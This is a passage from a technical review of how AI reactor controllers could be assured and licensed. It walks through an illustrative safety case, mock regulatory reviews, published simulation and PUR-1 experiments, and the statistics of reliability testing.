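These claims are easier to judge in a modest case, such as the one-rod controller described earlier, whose mechanical stops limit the rod's worth (its total effect on reactivity) to 0.02%. Suppose the controller is a trained model, the reactor runs at about half power, and the controller may move the rod only while power is between 47% and 53% of full power. The protection system trips the reactor at 60%. The figures are illustrative. Adelard would call this "limited control" and recommends that regulators and developers learn to assess such systems before they attempt full autonomy.

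The top claim is that the controller cannot by itself cause a trip or breach a safety limit, and that it holds power better than the conventional loop it would replace. The performance claim is necessary because limits on the controller's output are not enough to justify using AI. As Adelard observes, a random number generator would also be safe if all its possible outputs were safe.

A short calculation supports the first part. Suppose each additional percentage point of full power heats the fuel enough to remove 0.01% of reactivity. If the controller wrongly withdraws the whole rod, power rises until the two effects balance:

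ΔP = 0.02% / (0.01% per point) = 2 points

Starting from the top of the band, the reactor would settle at 55% power, 5 percentage points below the trip. Power may go a little higher for a few seconds because the fuel takes time to heat up, so a simulation has to confirm the peak.

The result of this calculation depends on the rod's worth and the strength of the heating effect, not on the neural network. Engineers can measure both quantities, but both can change, since a rod's effect depends on the positions of its neighbours and the fuel's properties change as it burns. If the heating effect were half as strong, power would rise by 4 points, to 57%. If the rod were also worth twice as much, power would rise by 8 points and the reactor would trip. The envelope must therefore exclude fuel conditions and rod positions for which the figures no longer hold.

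The safety case must also allow for other faults that occur after the controller has made its worst mistake. If the plant's accident analysis assumes that power is at most 53% when a pump fails, engineers have to repeat it from 55%, because the controller's mistake might already have raised power to that level.

The table shows how the seven claims apply to this controller and how each changes if the same model only recommends rod movements to an operator.

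| Claim | If the controller moves the rod | If the model only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Defined function and envelope | Power of 47–53%, with stated ranges for temperature, coolant flow, fuel age and the other rods' positions | Remains |
| Plant stays within limits | The calculation above, measurements of rod worth, and simulated runs against the conventional loop | Weakens: crews must do at least as well with the advice as without it |
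| Detection and fallback | A separate program cuts power to the rod's motor when a reading leaves its range | Detection remains, but the fallback is only to withdraw the advice |
| Failures detected and bounded | Inspection of the stops, and a cap on movements per hour | Stops no longer bound the result if the operator can use other rods |
| People can take over | A switch disconnects the motor, and crews show that they notice a fault and use it | Falls away, but the operator needs time and separate readings to check the advice |
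| Resistance to tampering | Stops hold even if an intruder controls the software | The route to the motor falls away, but false readings and an altered model remain |
| Stays as tested | New rod measurements after refuelling, and full tests after retraining | Remains |

The cap on movements guards against a failure that the stops allow. Noise in a power reading could make the controller move the rod from one stop to the other every minute. Each movement would be safe, but the drive would make 1,440 strokes a day and power would keep swinging by up to 2 points. Stopping the rod is an acceptable fallback here because xenon would make power drift only over hours, and the crew could correct the drift with the other rods.

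For the same reason, the safety case for this design depends little on the claim about people. The reactor settles by itself, so the crew does not have to act within seconds. With a rod worth 0.2%, the same error would push power up towards the trip, and the safety case would have to rely on the monitoring program or the crew to stop the rod in time.

An evaluation needs to establish fewer claims about the adviser, but the stops no longer limit its mistakes. An owner could restore the limit by permitting the crew to follow the advice only with the small rod, but that limit would depend on people obeying a procedure rather than on metal stops.

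### A mock application and its review

Two US government laboratories, Argonne and Sandia, have tried out a review of this kind with NRC staff. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) presented the exercise in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* at an NRC workshop in September 2025. Argonne prepared a mock application for an AI monitoring system, and Sandia prepared the framework for evaluating it.

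The system monitors equipment that purifies liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility. Some advanced reactors use sodium as a coolant, and impurities in it can block narrow passages. A component called a cold trap chills the sodium so that the impurities come out of it. The application used PRO-AID, Argonne's physics-based diagnostic tool. Engineers first calibrate its model against training data and calculate the uncertainty in the model and the sensors. In operation the tool treats gaps between model and measurements as symptoms and ranks the possible faults by probability:

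P(fault | symptoms) ∝ P(symptoms | fault) × P(fault)

The last term is the prior probability, an estimate of how common the fault is before anyone looks at the symptoms.

The first of two steps in Sandia's framework is a checklist to decide whether an application is ready for review. It grades five aspects (performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability) on four levels. For performance, a test on a broad benchmark earns only the second level, "low confidence". Tests on the specific task earn medium confidence. The top level requires tests with end users and a strong account of the uncertainty.

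In the second step, reviewers assess safety under the same five headings. They examine the data and the accuracy, whether the model might behave unexpectedly in service, whether it is correct, whether anyone could subvert it, and whether users might misread it or trust it too much. Vilim and colleagues stress that the best-performing model might not give the safest system.

The slides list twelve themes in the reviewers' requests for more information. Three concern method: how Argonne divided its data, how the tool performed on the test portion, and how the physics models were verified. Two concern behaviour: how accuracy varies with each input, and what happens when operators remove a faulty sensor. The other seven concern deployment: what performance the tool must reach before use, how to check its uncertainty estimates, where to set the detection threshold, how to choose the prior probabilities,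 when to recalibrate, how the tool fits with maintenance procedures, and what logic it uses to decide that a sensor is faulty.

The choice of prior probabilities can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose an unusual temperature reading has two possible causes, a blocked cold trap and a faulty sensor. (The numbers are again illustrative.) A blocked trap would produce the reading 90% of the time and a faulty sensor 30% of the time. If the prior probability is 1 in 1,000 for the trap and 1 in 100 for the sensor, the weights are 0.0009 and 0.003, and the tool calculates a 77% probability that the sensor is faulty. If the sensor's prior is also 1 in 1,000, its weight falls to 0.0003, and the tool calculates a 75% probability that the trap is blocked. A new type of reactor may have too few recorded faults to show which prior is right.

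Uncertainty estimates are similarly hard to check. When the tool gives a fault a probability of 80%, that fault should be present in about 80% of such cases. Checking this requires many cases, but serious faults are rare.

The slides list the questions without Argonne's answers, but their lessons suggest what was difficult. Vilim and colleagues recommend that developers consider deployment while still researching the AI, and that reviewers pay close attention to it. They leave it to future work to derive the required accuracy from the AI's effect on the safety of the whole system. They expected to publish a full report in early 2026.

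Such a derivation might start from the harm to avoid. Suppose the trap blocks once in ten years, a routine inspection misses one blockage in ten, and the plant can accept one undetected blockage in a thousand years. If the AI misses a fraction *m* of blockages, independently of the inspection, then

0.1 × *m* × 0.1 ≤ 0.001

so *m* can be as high as 0.1, and detecting 90% of blockages is enough. Without the inspection, the AI would have to detect 99%. The same model could pass in one plant and fail in another. The two checks are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a faulty sensor could mislead both, and that would raise the required accuracy.

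The intergovernmental OECD Nuclear Energy Agency organised a comparable exercise on an AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), regulators, plant owners and technologists examined a mock case over two workshops. They concluded that explaining the AI's output is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences, and suggested checking it against fixed rules or physics models. The Argonne tool already contains physics models, but its reviewers still had to ask how anyone had verified those models.

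Both exercises dealt with monitoring. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* describes an earlier British pilot that came closer to AI that acts, with a mock case for robots working in constrained spaces. The walls of an enclosed space limit what a robot can do, much as the stops limit the control rod.

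## What have tests of AI reactor control shown?

Researchers have built AI that controls a reactor, nearly always a simulated one. These controllers usually do well in conditions like their training data and less well when the starting point or the length of the run changes. The published results include little about how they perform when equipment breaks. In one experiment, AI helped move a rod in a real reactor, but the reactor was very small and the announcement gave no performance figures.

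### A language model that writes rod commands

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to write control-rod commands. The model has 360 million parameters, few enough to train in six hours on one consumer graphics card. Given the reactor's present power and the power wanted, it writes a target position, a start time and a speed for each of two groups of rods, known as banks. KOMODO, an open-source simulator of a pressurised water reactor, then carries out the command and returns the power at the end of a fixed period.

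Lee and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first used valid rod commands without power figures, which taught it what a usable command looks like, and then commands paired with the power changes they produced. Without the first stage, the model reached the target in only 0.3% of runs. They also trained versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples and tested each on 2,000 new manoeuvres. The mean error in final power fell from 10.05% with the smallest training set to 0.61% with the largest.

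All these manoeuvres started with the first bank fully withdrawn and the second partly inserted. The researchers later trained another version on both this starting arrangement and one with the two positions swapped. The table gives the share of runs that ended close to the target.

| Training examples | Starting arrangement in the test | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
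| 1,000 | Original | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | Original | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | Original | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 100,000, both arrangements | Original | 67.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 100,000, both arrangements | Swapped | 58.4% | 90.3% | 98.2% |

The third row supports the paper's main claim that more data removed the large errors, but the last row shows that this claim is narrow. With the banks swapped, 1.8% of runs missed by more than 10%, and the worst missed by 21.2%, even though the model had trained on that arrangement. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated core, where the first bank moves six rod assemblies and the second only four, so each step of the first bank changes the power more.

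Lee and colleagues also compared the model with conventional control. A simple proportional rule reached the 5% band in 40.7% of runs, and a version with six settings for different sizes and directions of change reached it in 75.8%. But KOMODO accepts one command per run and gives no readings until the end, so these rules couldn't correct their errors during a run as an ordinary control loop does. The researchers acknowledge that their baselines do not represent good modern practice. The comparison shows that the model learned a task that a simple formula doesn't solve, but not that it would outperform a plant's existing control system.

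The model also moved a single bank in 96% of the tests, although such commands made up only about 60% of its training examples. The paper interprets this as the model working out which strategies are reliable. But the model learned only from prepared examples, never from the results of its own commands. The increase may have a simpler cause, because a language model that usually picks its most probable answer will use common patterns more often than they occur in its training data.

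### What the missed targets mean

With the largest training set, 53 of the 2,000 runs missed the target by more than 5%, and none by more than 10%. The paper also reports a worst error of under 2%, which contradicts this count. All the misses came from requests to change power by less than 10%, where the success rate was 86%. Nearly all of them occurred when the model moved both banks at once, which succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. Leaving the rods alone would have counted as a success for requested changes of less than about 5%, so some of these commands may have been worse than doing nothing.

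The 97.4% also depends on the mix of requests. The figures imply that small changes made up about a fifth of the test. At a plant where they made up half, the same model would succeed in

0.5 × 86% + 0.5 × 100% = 93%

of manoeuvres, without any change in the model.

A controller can miss its power target without causing a safety failure. If an operator asks for a cut from 100% to 92% and the reactor settles at 98%, power hasn't fallen as far as requested, but it's still within the permitted range and the operator can correct it. Overshooting by the same amount during a rise to full power could cause a trip. The protection system exists to handle such control failures, and they become safety failures only if a limit that protects the fuel or the coolant boundary is exceeded.

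The score uses only the final power, so reaching the target does not show that a manoeuvre was safe. A run could count as a success even if power had passed a trip limit on the way, or if one part of the core had overheated while total power was correct. Lee and colleagues therefore claim reliability only for this task under the simulated conditions they sampled. They list sensor faults, degraded rod drives and unfamiliar conditions as untested, and the model does not estimate its own uncertainty. For now, they suggest using the model to propose commands, which a simulator would check and an operator would approve.

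### Copying a conventional optimiser

A study from the French reactor builder Framatome and the Centre Borelli, a research centre, scored its controllers on whether they respected a safety limit. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, worked on load-following, in which a plant raises and lowers its power to suit the grid. In a large core, such changes make xenon build up unevenly and can push power towards the top or the bottom. Engineers measure this with the axial offset:

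AO = (P_top − P_bottom) / (P_top + P_bottom)

The controller had to keep the offset inside a fixed band throughout by adding boron to the coolant or diluting it.

A conventional program can already do this by model predictive control. At each step it uses a physics model to simulate the coming period, searches for the lowest-cost sequence of boron changes that stays inside the limits, and starts to carry it out. Then it repeats the search with new readings. The search is slow, taking about six minutes of computing for a simulated two-day run. The researchers recorded the program's choices in 260 such runs, about 80,000 examples, and trained neural networks to copy them. They then ran each network in 100 further simulations and used the program to provide the right choices for the situations the network reached, so that it could learn to recover from its own errors.

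According to the companion paper, *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026), the controller has the turbine's power schedule 30 minutes ahead, and the boron changes represent those a human operator would make. The same network could therefore be used to advise operators at a plant.

Four designs were each tested on 1,000 new two-day runs. Two combined all the readings in one internal representation, while the other two used separate ones for slow quantities such as xenon, fast quantities such as neutron power, and the power schedule.

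| Network design | Average difference from the optimiser's commands | Runs inside the limit, network alone | Runs inside the limit, network and optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Shared, twice as large | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Separate representations | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Separate, with less overlap inside each | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100% |

The last design matched the optimiser's commands most closely but broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, about twice as often as the third design. Average error doesn't show where in the band the errors occur, and a small error near the edge can matter more than a large one in the middle. The 1,000 runs amount to 2,000 days of operation, so even the best network working alone would have had a run with a breach about once every three months, and the worst about once every 26 days.

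In the last column, the network supplies only a first guess, which the optimiser improves and checks against the limit. This removed every breach in three designs and nearly all in the fourth. However, it cut computing time by only about 15% compared with the optimiser alone, whereas a network by itself ran 17 times faster. The reduction was larger for abrupt schedule changes, because the optimiser's usual first guess is then a poor one.

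The optimiser is a practical way to use a learned controller without having to trust it, but it can check the limit only against its own model of the reactor. The tests varied the power schedule and the state of the xenon but not the plant itself, so they don't show what would happen if a valve stuck or the core had aged differently from the model.

### Noise and longer runs on a microreactor

Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their controller feedback at every step. They simulated the Holos-Quad, a gas-cooled design small enough for a shipping container. It uses eight rotating drums instead of rods to adjust power. Each drum has neutron-absorbing material on one side, and turning that side away from the core raises reactivity. If θ is the angle turned from the position nearest the core, the reactivity added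 is approximately

ρ(θ) = (ρ_max / 2) × (1 − cos θ)

A one-degree turn therefore has half as much effect at 30 degrees as at 90, which makes a controller with fixed constants harder to tune.

The researchers compared the learned controller with a PID controller, which adds a third term to the control loop described earlier, proportional to how fast the error is changing. The learned controller had been trained by reinforcement learning on short changes of power. In tests on similar changes, it followed the requested power more closely than PID. The researchers then tried runs of 300 minutes, far longer than any in its training, in which xenon became important. PID was more accurate in these runs, but the learned controller stayed within 1% of the target, a respectable result for a condition it had not trained on. PID's integral term cancels persistent errors, such as the slow drift caused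 by xenon.

When the researchers added random noise to the power readings, the learned controller had smaller errors than PID and moved the drums less. PID's derivative term, which responds to how fast the readings change, may explain part of this. If noise makes one reading 0.1 percentage points higher than the reading a second earlier, the term responds as if power were rising by 6 points a minute. Engineers can filter the readings or weaken the term, so the size of the learned controller's advantage depends on how well they tuned the PID controller.

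Random noise is also one of the easier sensor faults to handle, because it averages out over time. If a sensor drifts to read 2 points low, any controller that relies on it will run the reactor 2 points too high. Tests with random noise don't show whether a controller can handle a drifting sensor or a control drum that sticks halfway.

Tunkle and colleagues also gave each drum its own learning controller and rewarded the group for keeping the drums in symmetrical positions, which a single controller for all the drums had failed to learn. But their simulation, a point kinetics model, treats the whole core as a single point, so it cannot show whether one side of the core is hotter than the other. An earlier study, *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), addressed the distribution of power across the core. It used a fast approximation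 to a detailed core simulation and found drum positions that kept the peak in relative power at about 1.002, against a limit of 1.02. That controller chose positions for steady conditions, and its developers left following power from moment to moment for later work. Neither study tests a controller that has to follow changes in power while keeping it evenly distributed across the core.

AI can also assist a conventional control loop rather than replace it. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID control* describes a learned signal that corrects the PID output in anticipation of a change in load. The correction was meant to steady the temperature at a steam generator's outlet while power changed by 9 to 15% a minute. An engineer could cap the correction to limit how much a bad one would disturb the loop.

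### Start-up, shutdown and emergencies in Korean simulators

Korean groups have concentrated on operations that keep a crew busy for hours. Bae, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant*, trained a controller to heat a pressurised water reactor before start-up. It adjusted four valves and a heater together to manage temperature, pressure and the amount of coolant. If a training run aimed for one temperature and reached another, the training program stored it as a successful example of reaching the second, so the controller could also learn from failed runs. Tunkle and colleagues report that the controller met its control targets and safety requirements in the simulator. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers for Automatic Cold Shutdown* (2022), from Chosun University and the Korea Atomic Energy Research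 Institute, tested a learned controller against PID in the opposite operation, cooling the plant down.

A newer study shows how much depends on the reward. Seoung and Lee (2026), in *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control*, worked on one part of the job, the water level in the pressuriser. This is a tank of water and steam that sets the pressure of the coolant. Starting from a level *L* of about 70% or 30%, the controller moved two valves every 12 seconds to bring it to 50%. Its reward at each step was

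*r* = *b* − *w*₁ (*L* − 50)² − *w*₂ max(0, 50 − *L*)²

where the bonus *b* is 10 when the level is within one point of the target and zero otherwise. The middle term penalises any error, and the last adds a penalty for being below the target. A second learning program adjusted extra hints that sped up the training.

Seoung and Lee tried four ratios of *w*₂ to *w*₁ in each direction, with about 10,000 simulated runs for each. On the way down, a ratio of 10 gave a lower mean squared error than leaving out the extra penalty (267 against 304) and a lower average penalty for low level (0.011 against 1.414). On the way up, raising the ratio from zero to 20 cut the penalty from 4.06 to 2.90 but increased the squared error from 51 to 88. Training cannot determine which of the two matters more, so someone has to decide.

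In the study, a level below 50% counts as a safety violation, but 50% is the target, not a limit. The simulator ended a run only if the level fell below 17% or rose above 99%, or if the combination of pressure and temperature left its allowed range. The results are also erratic. On the way down, ratios of 10, 20 and 30 gave penalties of 0.011, 0.517 and 0.188. With one training exercise for each ratio, it's hard to tell the effect of the ratio from luck. The figures are averages over the last 200 training runs, not results from a separate test.

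There is less evidence on emergencies. Dae-il Lee's 2023 doctoral dissertation at Chosun University, *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach from start-up to emergency operation. An emergency controller needs a simulator that remains accurate after equipment has failed, but plants have the fewest measurements for checking a simulator under those conditions. The controller would also operate at the third level of defence in depth, where a wrong action could counteract the safety systems.

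### An adviser built from digital twins

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) recommends actions to the operators of advanced reactors, both in normal operation and in accidents, but does not carry them out itself. It relies on digital twins, which are computer models of a particular plant kept up to date with live measurements. *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024) describes how NAMAC works and proposes a way to score its trustworthiness.

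NAMAC first estimates quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel. It then generates possible responses, forecasts what the reactor would do after each, and recommends the best. At set times afterwards, a separate program called the discrepancy checker compares the state of the reactor with the forecast and signals for a trip if the difference exceeds a limit. It also signals for a trip if the uncertainty in the neural network's estimates indicates that the reactor has entered conditions the training data did not cover.

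Few of the other systems here include a check of this kind, but the check is not fully independent. The checker has no instrument reading for the fuel temperature, so it relies on a new estimate from the same kind of diagnostic model that fed the forecast. If a drifting sensor distorts the model's output both times, the forecast and the new estimate may agree while both are wrong. The system also treats every unfamiliar condition as a reason to trip, so it will shut down a healthy reactor if the limit on uncertainty is too strict.

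Wang and colleagues define trustworthiness as an assurance that the system will work as expected. They divide it into reliability, security, safety, resilience, privacy and explainability, but score only safety. Safety depends on whether the recommendations are correct and timely. The researchers assume timeliness and divide correctness into the adequacy of the digital twins and the adequacy of the workflow that connects them.

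The researchers then turn this tree into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which evidence about the lower items changes the estimate for the higher ones. One score uses evidence from development, such as the quality of the training data and the results of tests. The researchers grade this evidence partly on a scale from 0 to 3 that engineers use for simulations. The other score is for a system in service and uses the results of the coverage and discrepancy checks.

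A small example with invented numbers shows how such a score arises. The evidence makes it 90% likely that the twins are adequate and, independently, 95% likely that the workflow is. Both are then adequate with a probability of 0.855, exactly one with 0.14 and neither with 0.005. If recommendations are correct with a probability of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1 in those three cases, then

P(correct) = 0.855 × 0.99 + 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

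The 0.5 is a judgement, and an expert who preferred 0.2 would get 0.87 from the same evidence. The method exposes such judgements to argument, which is its strength, as Wang and colleagues claim. But the result looks like a measured success rate, and this is a weakness because a score of 0.92 does not mean that 92 recommendations in 100 will be right.

The study also leaves out some of the harder parts of the system by assuming that NAMAC always chooses the best response and can always find a diagnostic twin that meets the requirements. Both assumptions would need separate evidence before an operator relied on NAMAC's advice in an accident.

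### Moving a rod at Purdue

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, a release dated 13 July 2026, describes work on a real reactor, PUR-1. The laboratory worked with the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Purdue University, which owns the reactor. The system linked three sites: the reactor in Indiana, the computers in Idaho that calculated the rod movements, and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia that provided the connection to the reactor's digital twin. The laboratory's data platform, DeepLynx, delivered the instructions.

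The team controlled only an auxiliary rod, using it to smooth out small fluctuations while the reactor ran at steady power. They began with a conventional digital control loop, which showed that the remote connection worked. Then they made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement-learning model that ran inside physics simulation software. Nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand during the live adjustments. The reactor's own safety systems stayed in full control and could overrule the remote system. Testing the conventional loop first was sensible because it would have exposed a communications fault before the learned model added another possible cause of failure.

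The release establishes that AI can take part in controlling a real reactor across a long-distance connection, but it doesn't report whether AI improved the control. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) adds that the work builds on a digital twin that the laboratory and Idaho State University demonstrated in 2023. The most important missing result is a comparison of the power fluctuations with the conventional loop and with the learned model. Neither account reports the length and number of the runs, the rod's worth, the delay in the connection, how the model was trained, or any test in which the connection failed. It's also unclear whether the model determined each rod movement itself or adjusted a conventional loop that did.

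### Purdue's own semi-autonomous design

Purdue has a separate project on the same reactor. The reactor's associate director described it in March 2026 in *Demonstrating Autonomous Architectures for Microreactors Under Prototypic Conditions in PUR-1* (Chatzidakis, 2026), slides for a review of the US microreactor programme. The project divides the job into four steps instead of training one network to go straight from readings to rod movements.

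A set of models first identifies what the reactor is doing, for example starting up or running at constant power, and checks for readings that don't fit. Fixed rules then limit the actions the system may consider. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, forecasts how the reactor would respond to each remaining action. Finally, a program rules out any action forecast to break a safety constraint, scores the rest on how good their consequences would be, and selects the highest-scoring one.

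An engineer can inspect each step separately, which is an advantage over a single network, but some steps protect better than others. In an illustrative case, a reactor is at 50% power, the requested level is 52% and the limit is 54%. A short rod withdrawal would bring it to 52% and a long one to 55%. If the forecasts are right, the system rejects the long withdrawal. If they are 3 points too low, the long withdrawal appears to end at 52%, so it passes the safety check and gets the best score. A fixed rule against long withdrawals would still block it, because the rule doesn't depend on the forecast. But if the permitted actions depend on the diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis could cause the system to apply the wrong rules.

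Chatzidakis lists the architecture as completed and shows tests of load-following and of false sensor data, but does not state error rates. He also warns that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions, which are rare in reactors, can limit what such models achieve.

### What a very small reactor cannot show

PUR-1 produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, some 300,000 times less than a large power reactor. Its core sits in a pool of water and drives no turbine. Immediately after a trip, its decay heat would be well under a kilowatt, less than an electric kettle uses. A controller there cannot cause the overheating from decay heat that makes power reactors dangerous, so a safe test provides almost no evidence about whether it could keep a power reactor cool.

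The physics a controller has to handle is also different at PUR-1. At such low power, the fuel barely warms up and little xenon forms. The core is too small for power to swing back and forth between its top and bottom, so the limit that Framatome's networks broke would hardly matter there. PUR-1 also has no steam generators, feedwater pumps or pressuriser, and it doesn't have to meet sudden increases in electricity demand from a grid.

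A low-power reactor is harder to control in one respect, because its fuel heats up too little to offset added reactivity. The one-rod controller in the earlier example could raise power by only 2 percentage points because the fuel got hotter and offset the reactivity it added. At low power, the same 0.02% of added reactivity would raise power by about 3% almost at once and then double it every four or five minutes, until someone moved a rod or the protection system tripped the reactor. A delay of a second or two in the connection wouldn't matter at that rate, but a success at steady power doesn't show that the connection would work during a fast change.

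Hardware provides things a simulator can only imitate, such as the noise of real instruments, the play in a real rod drive and the true delays between three sites. PUR-1 would be a good first check for a controller trained in a point kinetics simulation, since its small core behaves much like the single point in the equations. The next test would need a reactor that runs at enough power for temperature and xenon to affect reactivity.

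### Announced plans

Some announced projects are much more ambitious. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented plans to build AI into its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), from design to operation and maintenance. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026), citing the newspaper *China Daily*, lists five layers planned for the AI: shared data, physics-based models, control of physical systems, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". China also plans an engineering test platform. The article contains no test results, so ADANES, like the planned PROMETHEUS demonstration, is for now only evidence of intent.

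Results from the studies above would not easily carry over to it. An accelerator-driven reactor normally keeps its core below *k* = 1, so the chain reaction cannot sustain itself, and a particle beam supplies the missing neutrons. At *k* = 0.97, each neutron from the beam leads to about 33 in total (1 / (1 − *k*)), and switching off the beam stops the chain reaction. An AI controller would mainly adjust the beam, and an independent switch that cuts it would be a strong safeguard, although the core would still need cooling afterwards. The fifth layer is more troubling because, if "continuous evolution" means that the models keep learning while the reactor runs, any tests will soon be out of date.

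## How much testing would be enough?

Three of Framatome's designs, each a neural network working with an optimiser, stayed within their limit in all 1,000 simulated runs. A system that breached the limit once every 334 two-day runs, or about once every 22 months, would still have a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 without a breach. Engineers can calculate how many tests they need to support a claim, and computers can now run very large numbers of them. It is harder to show that the tests represent the plant, especially when developers trained the system rather than programmed it.

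### The zero-failure rule

A demand is an occasion on which a system has to act. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and the result of one demand does not affect the next. It then passes *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To exclude a failure probability of *p* or more at 95% confidence, a tester needs enough demands that such a system would pass them all no more than one time in twenty:

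(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For a failure probability of one in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 demands without a failure.

A controller runs continuously, so its failures are better counted per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends using a failure rate for systems that actively control a dangerous process and a probability of failure on demand for safety systems that act only when needed. With a rate of λ failures an hour, the chance of running *T* hours without failure is e^(−λ*T*), and the same reasoning gives *T* ≥ 3 / λ. To exclude a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours, the controller must run without failure for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. Ten computers that each simulate the plant at 100 times its real speed would complete those hours in less than two weeks.

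The table shows how many demands a test would need to exclude a failure probability of one in 10,000. One failure during the test raises that number by more than half.

| Failures during the test | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 66,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 100,000 |

For the controller, one failure turns 34 years into 54.

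These numbers assume that the fault stays in the system, but a regulator is unlikely to accept a protection system with a known fault. Repairing the fault and restarting the original test after each failure would give a system repeated chances to pass by luck. Excluding a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence requires 4,603 demands without a failure. A system that does fail once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing this test on each attempt, so after 69 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once, even if nobody repaired anything.

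Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, close the loophole by counting earlier failures when setting the length of the test after a repair. Their calculation first requires the system to handle 4,602 demands without failure. If it fails on the 1,000th, it must handle another 5,635 without failure after the repair, more than in the original test. If it fails on the last one, another 2,033 are enough. An early failure requires more further testing because it is evidence that the system was poorly built. The calculation still assumes that the repair introduces no new fault.

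Passing the test does not mean that the failure probability equals the target. As Littlewood and Wright warn, the remaining 1% of doubt covers every worse value, up to certain failure. They prefer to predict how the system will perform over a stated period. If every value of *p* seemed equally likely at the start, a system that has passed *n* demands will pass the next *m* with probability

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

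After 4,602 passes, the chance of getting through 100 more without a failure is about 98%.

### Why testing alone cannot support the highest claims

Two papers published in 1993 showed that testing for very high reliability can take impossibly long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

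Repairing faults during testing does not help enough, because the frequent ones appear first and the rare ones take increasingly long to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the repair record of one experimental program and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before it met the target. The last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

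Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the other direction. If nothing else is known about a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure. An engineer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must have almost that much confidence in the system before testing begins.

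Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their one-in-a-billion target takes only 1.3 years. Reactor protection systems can also go years between demands, but testing them is slower because each simulated demand has to follow the plant for minutes. At ten minutes per test, the 1.3 years would become 7,900.

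None of this rules out modest claims. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they objected to being credited with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because it depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

### Evidence from outside the test

A developer can try to start from something better than ignorance, such as a record of similar products. If a company has met its target with all ten of its earlier systems, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. Littlewood and Strigini regard even this as optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in an important way, and software engineers have no good measure of similarity. Developers of AI reactor controllers don't yet have such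 a record.

Conservative Bayesian methods need a smaller judgement. The assessor states only a probability θ that the system contains no fault at all, then assumes the worst about the remaining possibilities. After *n* demands without failure, the chance of failure on the next one is at most the largest value, over all *p*, of

(1 − θ) *p* (1 − *p*)^*n* / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 passes, the result is about one in 25,000. With θ = 0.5 it is one in 3,600. These are strong results for only 1,000 tests, but they depend on a real chance that the system is perfect. A short, carefully written program may have that chance. A neural network already known to miss some cases does not, so θ = 0 and the formula reduces to *p*. The largest value of *p* is 1, for a system that fails every time and passed the tests by extraordinary luck. The method therefore supports no claim about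 such a network, however many tests it has passed. The method suits the conventional program that limits an AI much better than the AI itself.

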